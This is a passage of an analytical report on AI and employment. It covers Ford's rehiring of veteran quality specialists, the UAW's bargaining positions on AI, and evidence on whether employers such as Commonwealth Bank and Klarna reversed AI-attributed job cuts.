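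Education is a bigger problem. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates halves the gap to nine points. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to eight points, which is no longer statistically significant. Controlling for education may hide part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, or the smaller gap may show that young graduates have some other problem.

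The exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. The economists estimate that young workers' employment in these jobs has fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. In a large government survey that runs to 2024, the gap is just two points, which could be chance. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

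In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the gap extends to workers up to the age of 30, and the economists suggest that experience may protect people less in those jobs. They list receptionists and bookkeeping clerks among the jobs that people can't do from home and that have relatively high exposure to AI. MISA's members include receptionists, and the evidence that experience protects American engineers may not apply to them, even before accounting for differences in South Africa's labor market.

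### What may stay with people

New products are hard for any tool that learned from old ones. If Ford designs an unfamiliar battery cooling system, the tool has no warranty claims to learn from. But the veterans learned from old products too, and thirty years of experience with gasoline engines is less useful for an electric pickup. People probably still have an advantage, because they can reason about heat or vibration in a part they've never seen. That advantage shrinks as the company records more failures of a given part.

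Rare faults cause a similar shortage. If one connection in 100,000 fails in a certain way, a plant that makes a million of them has about ten examples. It can create more by misfitting connectors on purpose and photographing them, but only for faults that somebody has already thought of. Software can also flag anything unusual, but it will flag many harmless oddities too, and somebody has to decide which flags matter.

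Responsibility is a stronger reason than tacit knowledge to keep people involved, because better AI does not weaken it. If a tool approves a brake part that later fails, the company can't discipline the tool, and the injured driver will want to know who signed off on the design. An employer might reasonably keep a person to approve designs even if the tool made fewer mistakes. But this protects few jobs, and human approval protects the public only if the person who signs has the time and knowledge to disagree with the tool.

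In ten years, most people with that knowledge will be today's junior engineers. Juniors have traditionally learned by doing routine checks under supervision, work that companies are likely to automate first. If companies also hire fewer beginners, as the payroll data suggest, they could keep all their current experts and still run short when those experts retire. Ford seems to understand the danger, since a spokesperson told Rogelberg that the specialists were "teaching the next generation to prevent problems before they ever start."

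A single company has a weak incentive to solve this problem because it can recruit people whom others have trained. Ford itself hired some of its veterans from suppliers. If every carmaker relies on this, eventually there will be nobody to recruit. For a union, this is a better argument than irreplaceability because it gives employers a reason to keep hiring and training young people even if AI becomes very good.

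### Do experts who train AI replace themselves?

Rosenholtz suspected in Motor1 that Ford's veterans were training their own replacements. Whether that proves right depends on what their expertise consists of. If it is mostly a memory of past failures, they can pass it on once, and Ford will then need fewer of them. If it is mostly an ability to work out how a new design might fail, the tools will need new training for every generation of vehicles.

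Ford could test whether it still needs its specialists by having them and the tool separately review the next 50 designs, with neither given access to the other's list of faults. Other engineers would then bench-test every suspected fault to see whether it was real. Suppose the specialists found 32 real faults and the tool found 28, with 24 on both lists. The specialists would have caught eight faults that the tool missed, and the tool would have caught four that they missed, so Ford would be foolish to give up either at that stage.

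A year later Ford could repeat the exercise with 50 new designs. If the number of faults that only the specialists found had dropped from eight to one, their knowledge would clearly be passing into the software. Ford could then stop the veterans' training of the tool for two years and test it again on newer vehicles. If the number stayed at one, the veterans would have made themselves replaceable as fault-finders, though not as mentors. If it climbed back to six, Ford would still need people who can teach the tool, and it would need to keep producing such people. (Some faults would escape both and appear only in later warranty claims, so the test would flatter everyone a little.)

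Ford has not published anything like this. Outsiders can watch whether Ford fills the posts of specialists who retire over the next few years, though this is a cruder sign. Leaving the posts empty would be consistent with successful training, but also with ordinary cost-cutting.

Training a tool may hurt other specialists more than the ones who train it. Ford can copy a trained tool to every engineering office for far less than it would cost to hire an expert in each. A veteran in Michigan could keep a good job until retirement while the tool they trained removes the reason to hire a second veteran elsewhere.

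## How the UAW and other unions argue about AI and jobs

Shawn Fain is the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union for hourly workers at Ford's American plants. He fears that AI will work too well, and has warned that car factories could one day run largely without people. MISA reached almost the opposite conclusion, taking Ford's disappointing quality tools as proof that AI cannot replace human judgment. A union that expects AI to succeed needs different demands, about who gets the savings and who decides how employers use the technology.

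### Who has used the Ford case

MISA's July statement is the clearest example of a union citing Ford's 350 specialists in an argument about AI. The UAW and the rank-and-file groups that often criticize its leaders do not appear to have mentioned them publicly. MISA may not be the only one, though, since Unifor in Canada, IG Metall in Germany or one of South Africa's larger unions could have raised the case without attracting much notice.

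American coverage could easily leave the impression that the UAW had responded to Ford's rehiring. Rogelberg's Fortune article about the specialists quoted Fain as saying "We are in a fight for humanity," though she made clear that the speech came from earlier in the month. Fain gave it on 16 June 2026, nine days before Bloomberg's report. A roundup in the trade magazine IndustryWeek by Wilk, Putre and colleagues (2026), *Ford Engineers Beat AI, and Unions Are Finding Their Groove*, joined the two subjects in its headline but treated them as separate stories.

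One likely reason for the UAW's silence is that few, if any, of the specialists are members. The union represents some salaried staff at Ford under an agreement for salaried bargaining units (UAW, 2024), but no public account places any of the 350 specialists in those units. Senior engineers who audit other teams' designs also differ greatly from the union's core membership.

The confusion between engineers and inspectors matters because the UAW's contract with Ford covers at least some inspectors. The contract changes that the union published after its last talks with Ford include a letter on technical training for tooling and layout inspectors (UAW, 2023). If Ford had replaced inspectors with cameras, as some headlines implied, the UAW would probably have had members' jobs at stake and a strong reason to speak up.

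The case is also a poor illustration of Fain's message to members that AI is a profound threat, because Ford's AI fell short.

### What the UAW is asking for

Fain has demanded pay increases in line with productivity, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a say for workers in how companies introduce AI on the factory floor, and safeguards from Congress.

He took the last of these to Washington in April 2026, where he appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders and other union leaders. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), he said a few billionaires wanted all the profits and the working class had to get its "fair share". FOX 2 Detroit's *AI in the auto industry* reported the leaders would press for safeguards in future contracts and in law.

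Fain made the argument most fully in his speech to the UAW convention in June. *UAW convention delegates told labor movement is ‘at a crossroads’* (Belanger, 2026) reports that he told delegates productivity had soared while wages stayed flat, and called the difference "theft". He compared AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the 1990s, which he blames for destroying millions of jobs "on the false promises of shared prosperity". The number of jobs lost to NAFTA is disputed, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. Fain's point is that a change can make a country richer while the people who lose their jobs see none of the benefit.

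However, "flat" is a poor description of his own members' pay. In the same speech, he celebrated the large raises they won from Ford, General Motors (GM) and Stellantis in the 2023 strike.

Fain said AI had to be stopped "if" companies kept using it as an accessory to that theft, which stops short of rejecting it outright. He also objected to a future in which fewer and fewer workers have to "work harder, faster, and longer hours, typically for less money", until they follow the technology rather than direct it. His account of lost dignity is more definite than MISA's, because a union can measure line speed, hours and pay.

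The UAW's demands on AI still lack detail. The Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat* said that AI protections would be a central focus of the 2028 talks with the three Detroit carmakers, but that Fain had made no specific bargaining demands. He did not propose, for example, a notice period before a company installs a new system or a minimum number of jobs. In its own account of the day, the UAW (2026) reported that delegates had raised strike pay to $550 a week and committed $100 million to organizing and bargaining, but mentioned no demand about AI. Earlier in the year, Fain had set a four-item agenda of wages, pensions, health care and time off, according to People's World's *UAW’s Fain sets agenda for political activists*. AI was not a separate item, though the shorter week fits under time off.

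The vagueness may be tactical, since a union gains little by showing Ford its demands two years early. Fain will probably present them. He won a second four-year term in October with 68% of the vote, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026).

There are reasons to be careful with the union's warnings about technology. Haglund (2026) recalled in *Artificial intelligence is the UAW's latest life-threatening crisis* that a UAW white paper once projected that electric vehicles would put more than 30,000 engine and transmission jobs at risk. The fear was reasonable because electric cars have fewer parts. But the Trump administration then removed the incentives for buying them, and carmakers began spending billions on gasoline models again, so the projection was never really tested.

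A dispute at GM shows how hard it can be to tell why people lost work. Geekspin's *Unions are furious after GM replaces 1,000 workers with 50 robots* describes GM installing 50 "cobots", robots designed to work beside people, at its electric truck plant in Detroit while more than 1,000 workers were idle, many of them indefinitely. The UAW called this displacement. But for the headline to be right, each robot would have to do the work of 20 people, and the retreat from electric vehicles could explain the idle workers even without the robots. The robots may matter more later, if GM needs fewer people when production recovers.

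### Sharing the gains

Fain's main argument is that workers should share in what automation earns. This depends on AI succeeding, since otherwise there would be no gains to share. He had been making the argument for years before the Ford report. He testified at a Senate committee hearing titled, according to the UAW, "Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity", where the proposed remedy was a 32-hour week.

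Some arithmetic shows what a 32-hour week can and can't do. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers on 40 hours a week. It buys AI tools, each hour of work then produces more, and the plant goes on making the same number of cars. Everyone who stays keeps the same weekly pay. (The figures are invented.)

| Rise in output per hour | Jobs needed at 40 hours | Jobs needed at 32 hours | Change in total pay at 32 hours |
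|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 909 | 1,136 | +14% |
| 25% | 800 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 50% | 667 | 833 | −17% |
| 100% | 500 | 625 | −38% |

If output per hour rises 25%, the shorter week saves all 200 jobs the plant would otherwise cut, and the company's total pay doesn't change. But the workers receive the whole gain as free time, and the company still has to pay for the tools, so it would have little reason to buy them. If output per hour rises only 10%, the shorter week costs the company money. If it doubles, 375 jobs disappear even with everyone working 32 hours, unless the plant sells more cars or cuts the week again.

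Fain also wants pay to keep up with productivity, but the same gain can't fund both raises and shorter hours. With a 25% gain, the plant could give 800 people a 25% raise or 1,000 people an extra day off each week. Raises would go to the workers who remain, in many plants those with the most seniority, while shorter hours would keep jobs open for people who would otherwise lose theirs or never be hired. Defining a "fair share" therefore requires deciding how large it is and which workers it covers.

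Ford's engineers would get nothing from a UAW deal on either pay or hours unless they belonged to one of its bargaining units.

As AI improves, the union may have less power to insist on sharing the gains, even though larger gains strengthen the moral case for it. The 2023 strike worked because carmakers couldn't build cars without their workers. At the convention, Fain described a dream in which the UAW could stop production at Ford to win a dispute at a university. A plant that runs with a few dozen technicians would be much harder to shut down by walking out. Fain may see this too, since he told members that "the rainy day is now".

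If strikes become less effective, governments could share the gains from AI through taxes instead. Haglund notes that OpenAI has proposed a tax on robots and a public fund that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also backed a 32-hour week without a pay cut. Taxes and a public fund could benefit receptionists, engineers and people who have never had a job, none of whom can rely on a UAW contract.

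Ford's turnaround gives the UAW a more immediate argument. Chief executive Jim Farley credited it mostly to his employees' hard work, so the union could reasonably ask in 2028 for part of the savings he described, regardless of how much AI contributed. Ford could answer that its recall and warranty costs are still very high.

### The claim that workers are irreplaceable

American union leaders often praise human beings but seldom argue, as MISA did, that AI cannot do their members' work. At the April event, Sanders said "we believe in human beings", then predicted that millions of drivers would probably lose their jobs within a decade if nobody resisted. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, also implied that replacement was possible, telling the convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, that billionaires had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us".

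The best local support for MISA's view came from outside the unions. In April, two months before Ford's announcement, Joe Tavares, who works for a building technology company, told FOX 2 Detroit that quality assurance would be somewhat harder to automate than picking up and holding a piece of sheet metal. He was talking about relative difficulty.

A union that calls workers irreplaceable is asking the employer to keep or rehire people with knowledge that the software lacks. The argument therefore helps senior experts most. It can also help line workers whose skills are hard to copy, and Farley has said that Ford needs 6,000 technicians in its dealerships. But that is a shortage of people, which an employer can end by training more of them or buying machines. The argument helps junior workers least, because they don't yet have the experience that is supposed to protect them.

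An argument based on machines' failures can weaken as the machines improve. In the 1980s, GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, spent a reported $90 billion on robots and other automation. At the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, Haglund writes, the robots painted each other instead of the cars. A union could have called this proof that no machine would ever replace a skilled painter, but robots now do most of the painting in large car plants. Hyundai's new factory in Georgia has about one industrial robot for every two workers.

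Some unions avoid the problem by asking for a law that requires a human worker whether or not the machine needs one. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. Such a rule would remain in force, at least for a while, even if the technology improved. But if driverless cars became clearly safer on their own, the Teamsters would need a reason other than safety to defend it.

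### A say before AI arrives

Workers who have a say in an employer's plans can object while the plans can still change. They might ask for notice, test results, training or limits on how managers use a system. In South Africa, Section 189 requires an employer to consult once it contemplates dismissals, but by then it may have owned the machines for a year. A contract can require the employer to consult earlier.

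Ford's current contract with the UAW, from 2023, gives the union a modest version of this. The World Socialist Web Site (2023), which is hostile to the UAW's leaders, quotes a letter in the agreement that makes information about the "future of work" a "regular agenda item" for a national committee of managers and union officials. The topics include self-driving vehicles, virtual manufacturing and "industry 4.0", meaning factories that run on connected sensors and software. The quoted list doesn't include AI by name, but it is open-ended, and Ford's quality tools would fit under it.

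The union hears about new systems, but nothing in the quoted passage lets it refuse or delay one. The World Socialist Web Site also accuses UAW officials of hiding expected job losses from members. The letter isn't evidence of that, because it shows only that the two sides share information. It does show that workers depend on their representatives to pass on what they hear, which is a weakness of joint committees.

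The contract sets firmer limits on cameras. In a summary for its salaried members at Ford, the UAW (2023) says that negotiators added cameras to a letter on new technology. Ford agreed not to use them for production standards (the amount of work it expects from people) or to monitor members in order to start disciplinary action. The union won this a few months before Ford began rolling out its smartphone cameras in early 2024, an example of workers limiting a technology before it became common. Because the summary is for salaried members, it doesn't establish that the same limit covers assembly workers, who work closest to those phones.

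Suppose it does, and a phone photographs a loose connector at the same station four times in one shift. The software can alert the operator, who pushes the connector in. Ford isn't allowed to install the phone to build a disciplinary case against that operator, but a supervisor might notice the pattern even if Ford installed it to check parts. The summary's wording is about Ford's purpose in monitoring people, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether the supervisor may act on the pictures.

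Under this rule, Ford can still install as many cameras as it likes and employ fewer inspectors. The rule protects workers who keep their jobs, whatever their age or seniority, from one way of using the technology against them. It should become more valuable as AI improves, because software that can follow every movement of a worker's hands is far more powerful for setting the pace of work than software that only recognizes a loose plug.

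A clause to protect jobs would have to go further. In 2028 the UAW could ask Ford for six months' notice of any system that might reduce staffing, the results of a trial comparing the system with human inspectors, and a promise to lay nobody off until the trial ends. If the system performed worse than the inspectors, the workers would have a strong case for keeping their jobs. If it performed better, they could still negotiate over retraining, the pace of the rollout and who moves where. Having a say would therefore achieve less as AI improves, but it would still be useful. The clause would not protect people who apply for jobs after the trial, however, because Ford could reduce staffing by not replacing workers who leave.

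Laws could give people without a union a say, or at least some protection. At an AFL-CIO meeting on AI in early 2026, leaders called on Congress and the states for rules against workplace surveillance, the taking of workers' data and discrimination. *Punching In* (Weykamp, 2026) reported that Liz Shuler, the federation's president, also told employers that they would not "fire us by app just because a machine told you to". A rule against such firings would apply even if the machine's judgment were excellent, but it would do less for someone whose manager reads the machine's advice, agrees with it and signs the dismissal letter.

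The federation's 65 unions disagree on some AI policies. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders at the federation's June convention easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between big technology companies and working people. But several opposed the pause on building data centers that Sanders supports. Construction unions want that work, so a pause could mean fewer jobs for electricians now, even if it might protect assembly workers' jobs in ten years.

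Cheryl Thompson, a consultant who spent 31 years at Ford and began in the skilled trades, sees more room for a bargain. She told FOX 2 Detroit that plants using AI will need skilled workers to make it work, and that those workers will want to know how it leads to better pay, a career and "a seat at the table". Workers are in a good position to ask for that seat when a company needs them to get its tools working.

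Ford's experience with its design tools supports her, since the veteran engineers it neglected might have warned early on that the tools needed more than the design requirements. But those engineers probably had no union at Ford, so even a strong UAW clause would not have required Ford to consult them.

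## Whether other employers have reversed AI job cuts

MISA presented Ford's experience as a lesson for all industries. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a better example than Ford. It cut jobs because of AI and then reversed the decision, whereas nobody has established that Ford cut any jobs because of AI. But the bank's reversal covered only 45 jobs, and the payments company Klarna, which commentators cite just as often, had hired two people when its reversal made headlines. Surveys suggest that many employers have restored some of the jobs they cut, though nobody has measured how many.

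### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank linked 45 of them to a new AI voice bot, which iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* describes as a tool for sorting incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the union said this was the first time an employer had told it that AI was the reason for job cuts.

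Members of the Finance Sector Union said that call volumes were rising. In its account, *WIN*, the union says managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It accuses the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes, and it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the cuts in August. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank apologized and let the 45 people keep their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

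Neither side appears to have published how many of the 45 stayed. The bank reversed its decision after about three weeks, so many of them had probably not left yet and would not have needed rehiring. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, did not stay. She had helped test a chatbot's answers before the bank included her in the cuts. "Inadvertently, I was training a chatbot that took my job," she said, though the chatbot may not have been the same software as the voice bot. Some commentators fear that Ford's veterans will also train software that replaces them.

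The bank mainly misjudged how many calls to expect. The bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week, as the bank said, while total calls rose by more than that. The 2,000 figure also looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs, since it comes to about nine calls per person per working day. Most full-time call center agents answer far more, unless the calls are very long.

The link between AI and the job cuts is better documented here than in Ford's case, because the bank named an AI tool as the reason for particular cuts and then withdrew them. But the case offers little support for MISA's claim about tacit knowledge, since the union only had to show that calls were still coming in, not that its members had irreplaceable judgment. The bank's reversal is probably a more useful example than Ford's for a South African union in a Section 189 consultation, where the employer must disclose relevant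 information.

Commonwealth Bank went on to cut other jobs after the win. By September 2026 it had cut more than 1,000 that year by the union's count, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. AI did not necessarily cause most of these cuts. In July the union had accused the bank of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied.

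No other reversal in 2026 appears to be as well documented as Ford's. Recruiting News Network wrote in mid-2026 that several big companies planned to resume hiring and that some were bringing back the same people, but hiring plans don't show how many jobs returned. In October National Australia Bank said it would cut 1,500 jobs before Christmas, then only postponed the layoffs until late January. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that Australia's four biggest banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. A parliamentary committee summoned their chief executives to a two-day hearing in November, with AI and offshoring high on the agenda.

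### Klarna's two new agents

In early 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna launched a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI's technology and said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that outside service companies, not Klarna, employed the agents, and that Klarna now needed a little more than 2,000 of them instead of the usual 3,000. Klarna had laid off about 800 of its own staff in 2022, but he said none of them were customer service agents and the layoffs were unrelated to the chatbot.

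In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost. "What you end up having is lower quality," he said, and he promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. Newspapers reported this as a retreat from AI, but *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company had two new agents at that point, both freelance. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "still AI-first" and would continue not to replace employees who left.

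Two people are about 0.3% of 700. Klarna may have taken on many more since, but it gave no target, and heise online's *After AI offensive* described a small pilot group. The article also reported that several thousand outsourced agents were still answering Klarna's customers and that Siemiatkowski eventually wanted to replace them with Klarna's own people. Those agents could therefore lose their work to other humans as Klarna returns to human service.

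Accounts differ on what went wrong. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the bot couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction. Both may be right, since most questions were simple, such as whether a payment had gone through, and an average score can stay high even when the few people with hard problems get bad service. Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge, which doesn't fit Siemiatkowski's account that the agents were contractors.

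By November 2025, Klarna said its customer service bot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company's quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose by 19% over the year, from $42 million to $50 million. Active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

According to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said the headlines about Klarna changing course were wrong and that AI was getting more of the service work. In a later podcast, summarized by Customer Experience Dive, he said nobody had lost a job to the chatbot because the service companies moved their agents to other clients, though Klarna is poorly placed to know that. He also said he expected Klarna's own headcount to fall below 2,000 by 2030. It had already dropped from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left, according to Entrepreneur's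 *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*.

Klarna is at least as good an example of lasting cuts as of a reversal. At both Klarna and Ford, an executive admitted to trusting automation too much while continuing to invest in it. But Ford added about 350 specialists, while Klarna added a few freelancers as its workforce shrank. Klarna's hiring was misreported too. Information Age wrote that the company had "rehired" some of its service staff, though the agents Klarna replaced had never been on its staff.

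### What the surveys of regret measured

Most surveys and forecasts of employers' second thoughts about job cuts come from companies that sell something to employers. Orgvue, which published its survey in *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), sells workforce planning software. Forrester and Gartner sell research and advice, and their forecasts appear in Forrester's *Predictions 2026* and a Gartner press release (2026). Careerminds sells outplacement, which helps dismissed workers look for new jobs. Visier sells software for analyzing personnel data and used some of that data in *Layoff Boomerangs*.

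| Firm | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | Survey of 1,163 senior leaders in seven countries and Hong Kong, early 2025 | Of the 39% who had cut jobs because of AI, 55% admitted wrong decisions about the cuts |
| Forrester | Forecast | Half of AI-attributed layoffs will be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower pay |
| Gartner | Forecast, published with a survey of 321 customer service leaders | By 2027, half of companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire for similar work under other job titles |
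| Careerminds | Survey of companies that had made AI-led layoffs | 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles |
| Visier | Personnel records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | The same company later rehired 5.3% of the people it laid off, for whatever reason |

Commentators most often repeat Orgvue's finding that 55% of leaders who had cut jobs because of AI reported "wrong decisions". Those leaders make up about 21% of everyone in the survey. "Wrong decisions" is a broad phrase. A manager might think the company chose the wrong people, moved too fast or paid too much in severance, and still be glad to have fewer staff. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* changed the answer to 55% saying the cuts were "the wrong decision", which is a stronger claim.

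An employer that regrets a job cut may still not reverse it, because that means finding the money, recreating the post and persuading somebody to take it, perhaps after the best people have found other jobs. An employer could also rehire because business had picked up, without regretting the original cut.

The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, from August 2026, says Forrester found that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. Orgvue's figure is also 55%, so both may well come from Orgvue's survey rather than from two independent ones.

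Forrester's public summary doesn't explain how it arrived at its figure of half. Gartner's forecast is narrow, because only 20% of the service leaders in its survey, or about 64 people, had reduced their staff because of AI. Most of the leaders surveyed said headcount was stable even though they were serving more customers. An earlier Gartner press release (2025) predicted that half of organizations planning large cuts to customer service would abandon those plans by 2027. ITPro later presented this forecast as a research finding that half of companies intended to abandon such plans. Companies that abandon planned cuts also aren't rehiring anyone, because they haven't made those cuts.

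Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, has asked more directly about rehiring. It says three in ten employers eliminated positions after adopting AI. TechSpot reported that about 29% of the companies in the firm's survey of 2,000 hiring managers had rehired for the same roles. If that means 29% of all companies surveyed, nearly every employer that cut jobs brought some back. If it means 29% of those that cut jobs, as Forkast reports, only about 9% of all employers did. The second reading is much more plausible, partly because Robert Half's Canadian survey gave a similar result on that basis. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports that 34% of Canadian employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption had since restored the same or very similar ones.

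The reasons managers gave partly support MISA's case. About 40% in the larger survey said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% had underestimated how much human quality control they would need. But in Canada, higher business demand and the need for more human oversight were equally the most common reasons, at 38% each. Robert Half calls these "AI correction hires", although a company that rehires because demand has risen isn't necessarily correcting a mistake.

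Visier's figure is far lower than the others because it counts people who are rehired. If a company dismisses a clerk and gives the same job to someone else a year later, Careerminds could count the role as restored, but Visier would not count the clerk as rehired. Visier's figure is therefore the relevant one for dismissed workers, but it covers layoffs for every reason, so it can't show whether people who lose jobs to AI return more often than other laid-off workers.

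### Why lasting cuts get less attention

When a company replaces people with AI and then asks them back, journalists have a good story about a confident executive's mistake and a kind of justice for the workers. They have no event to report when a company's chatbot keeps working for two years. Unions also publicize the reversals they win.

Press coverage could make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 employers cut jobs because of AI, and 50 of them reverse the decision. If the press covers 20 of those reversals and runs follow-up stories on only five of the 950 employers whose cuts lasted, 80% of the 25 stories would be about reversals, although only 5% of the employers reversed their cuts.

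There is some bias in the other direction, because an embarrassed employer may restore jobs without telling anyone. Both Forrester and The Next Web use the word "quietly". Readers can't tell from press coverage alone which bias is larger.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The pace has increased. According to Forkast, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 87,714 AI-attributed job cuts in the United States in the first five months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. These numbers are still small compared with overall layoffs. American employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026 alone, according to government figures cited by Gallup, and Challenger's monthly average for 2026 is less than 1% of that.

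Neither count shows how many jobs came back. Total employment gives a rough indication because it includes any rehiring. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though that doesn't establish that chatbots caused it. If employers everywhere were rehiring the agents they had replaced, the total should have recovered.

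Klarna's 700 agents would probably appear in Revelio's total if their employers let them go or stopped hiring, but not in a count of layoffs, because Klarna announced none. A layoff count would also leave out the employees Klarna never replaced, so it would miss what may be the most common way AI removes jobs.

### When AI gets the blame for other cuts

Employers have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Greater efficiency sounds better to investors than overhiring or falling sales. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reported a survey by the career site Resume.org in which six in ten companies made AI a scapegoat for layoffs. Andrea Derler of Visier called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs" in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). Gartner's Kathy Ross said the wider economy had influenced most of the recent cuts.

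Other employers attribute layoffs to AI that they don't have yet. Forrester's J. P. Gownder told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that when Forrester asks companies planning such layoffs whether a mature AI application is ready to take over the work, they say no nine times out of ten. In these cases managers cut jobs because they believed AI could do the work, but it has not replaced anyone.

Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts. Information Age notes that the Australian telecom company Telstra said AI was not the reason for its plan to cut more than 500 jobs. That may be true, but an employer that has seen the public anger at Klarna has some incentive to say so.

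A reversal supports MISA's case for human judgment only if AI was really doing the work. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused Commonwealth Bank of "using AI as a cover for slashing secure jobs". If she is right, the bank's reversal discredits its excuse for the cuts but gives little evidence of what a voice bot can do. A union can't easily argue both that AI was only a pretext and that the reversal proves AI failed.

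### What would give a true reversal rate

A researcher would have to start with every job cut attributed to AI in a given period, including those that never made the news, and separate the cuts employers made from those they only announced. The researcher would then track each job for about two years, recording who did the work, where and for what pay. Payroll records, like those economists have used to compare younger and older workers, would help, but they don't include the reason for a cut, so the researcher would also need each employer's stated reason and evidence that an AI tool was in use at the time.

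The result would then depend heavily on the definition of a reversal. Suppose employers cut 1,000 posts because of AI, and two years later:

- 60 are back with the person who held them before
- 140 are back with somebody new
- contractors abroad do the work of another 200
- 600 are still gone

To illustrate with invented figures, the reversal rate could be 6% if we count rehired workers, 20% if we count restored posts, and 40% if we include jobs that return offshore, as Forrester's forecast does. All three would be correct, but only rehiring, which the first rate measures, helps the people who lost their jobs.

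The researcher would also need a comparison with layoffs unrelated to AI, because companies refill some posts after almost any round of cuts. If employers restored 15% of posts at home after those layoffs, AI cuts would be only five percentage points more likely to be reversed. The researcher would then need to keep tracking restored jobs, since an employer that restores a post because its software isn't good enough may well cut it again when the software improves.
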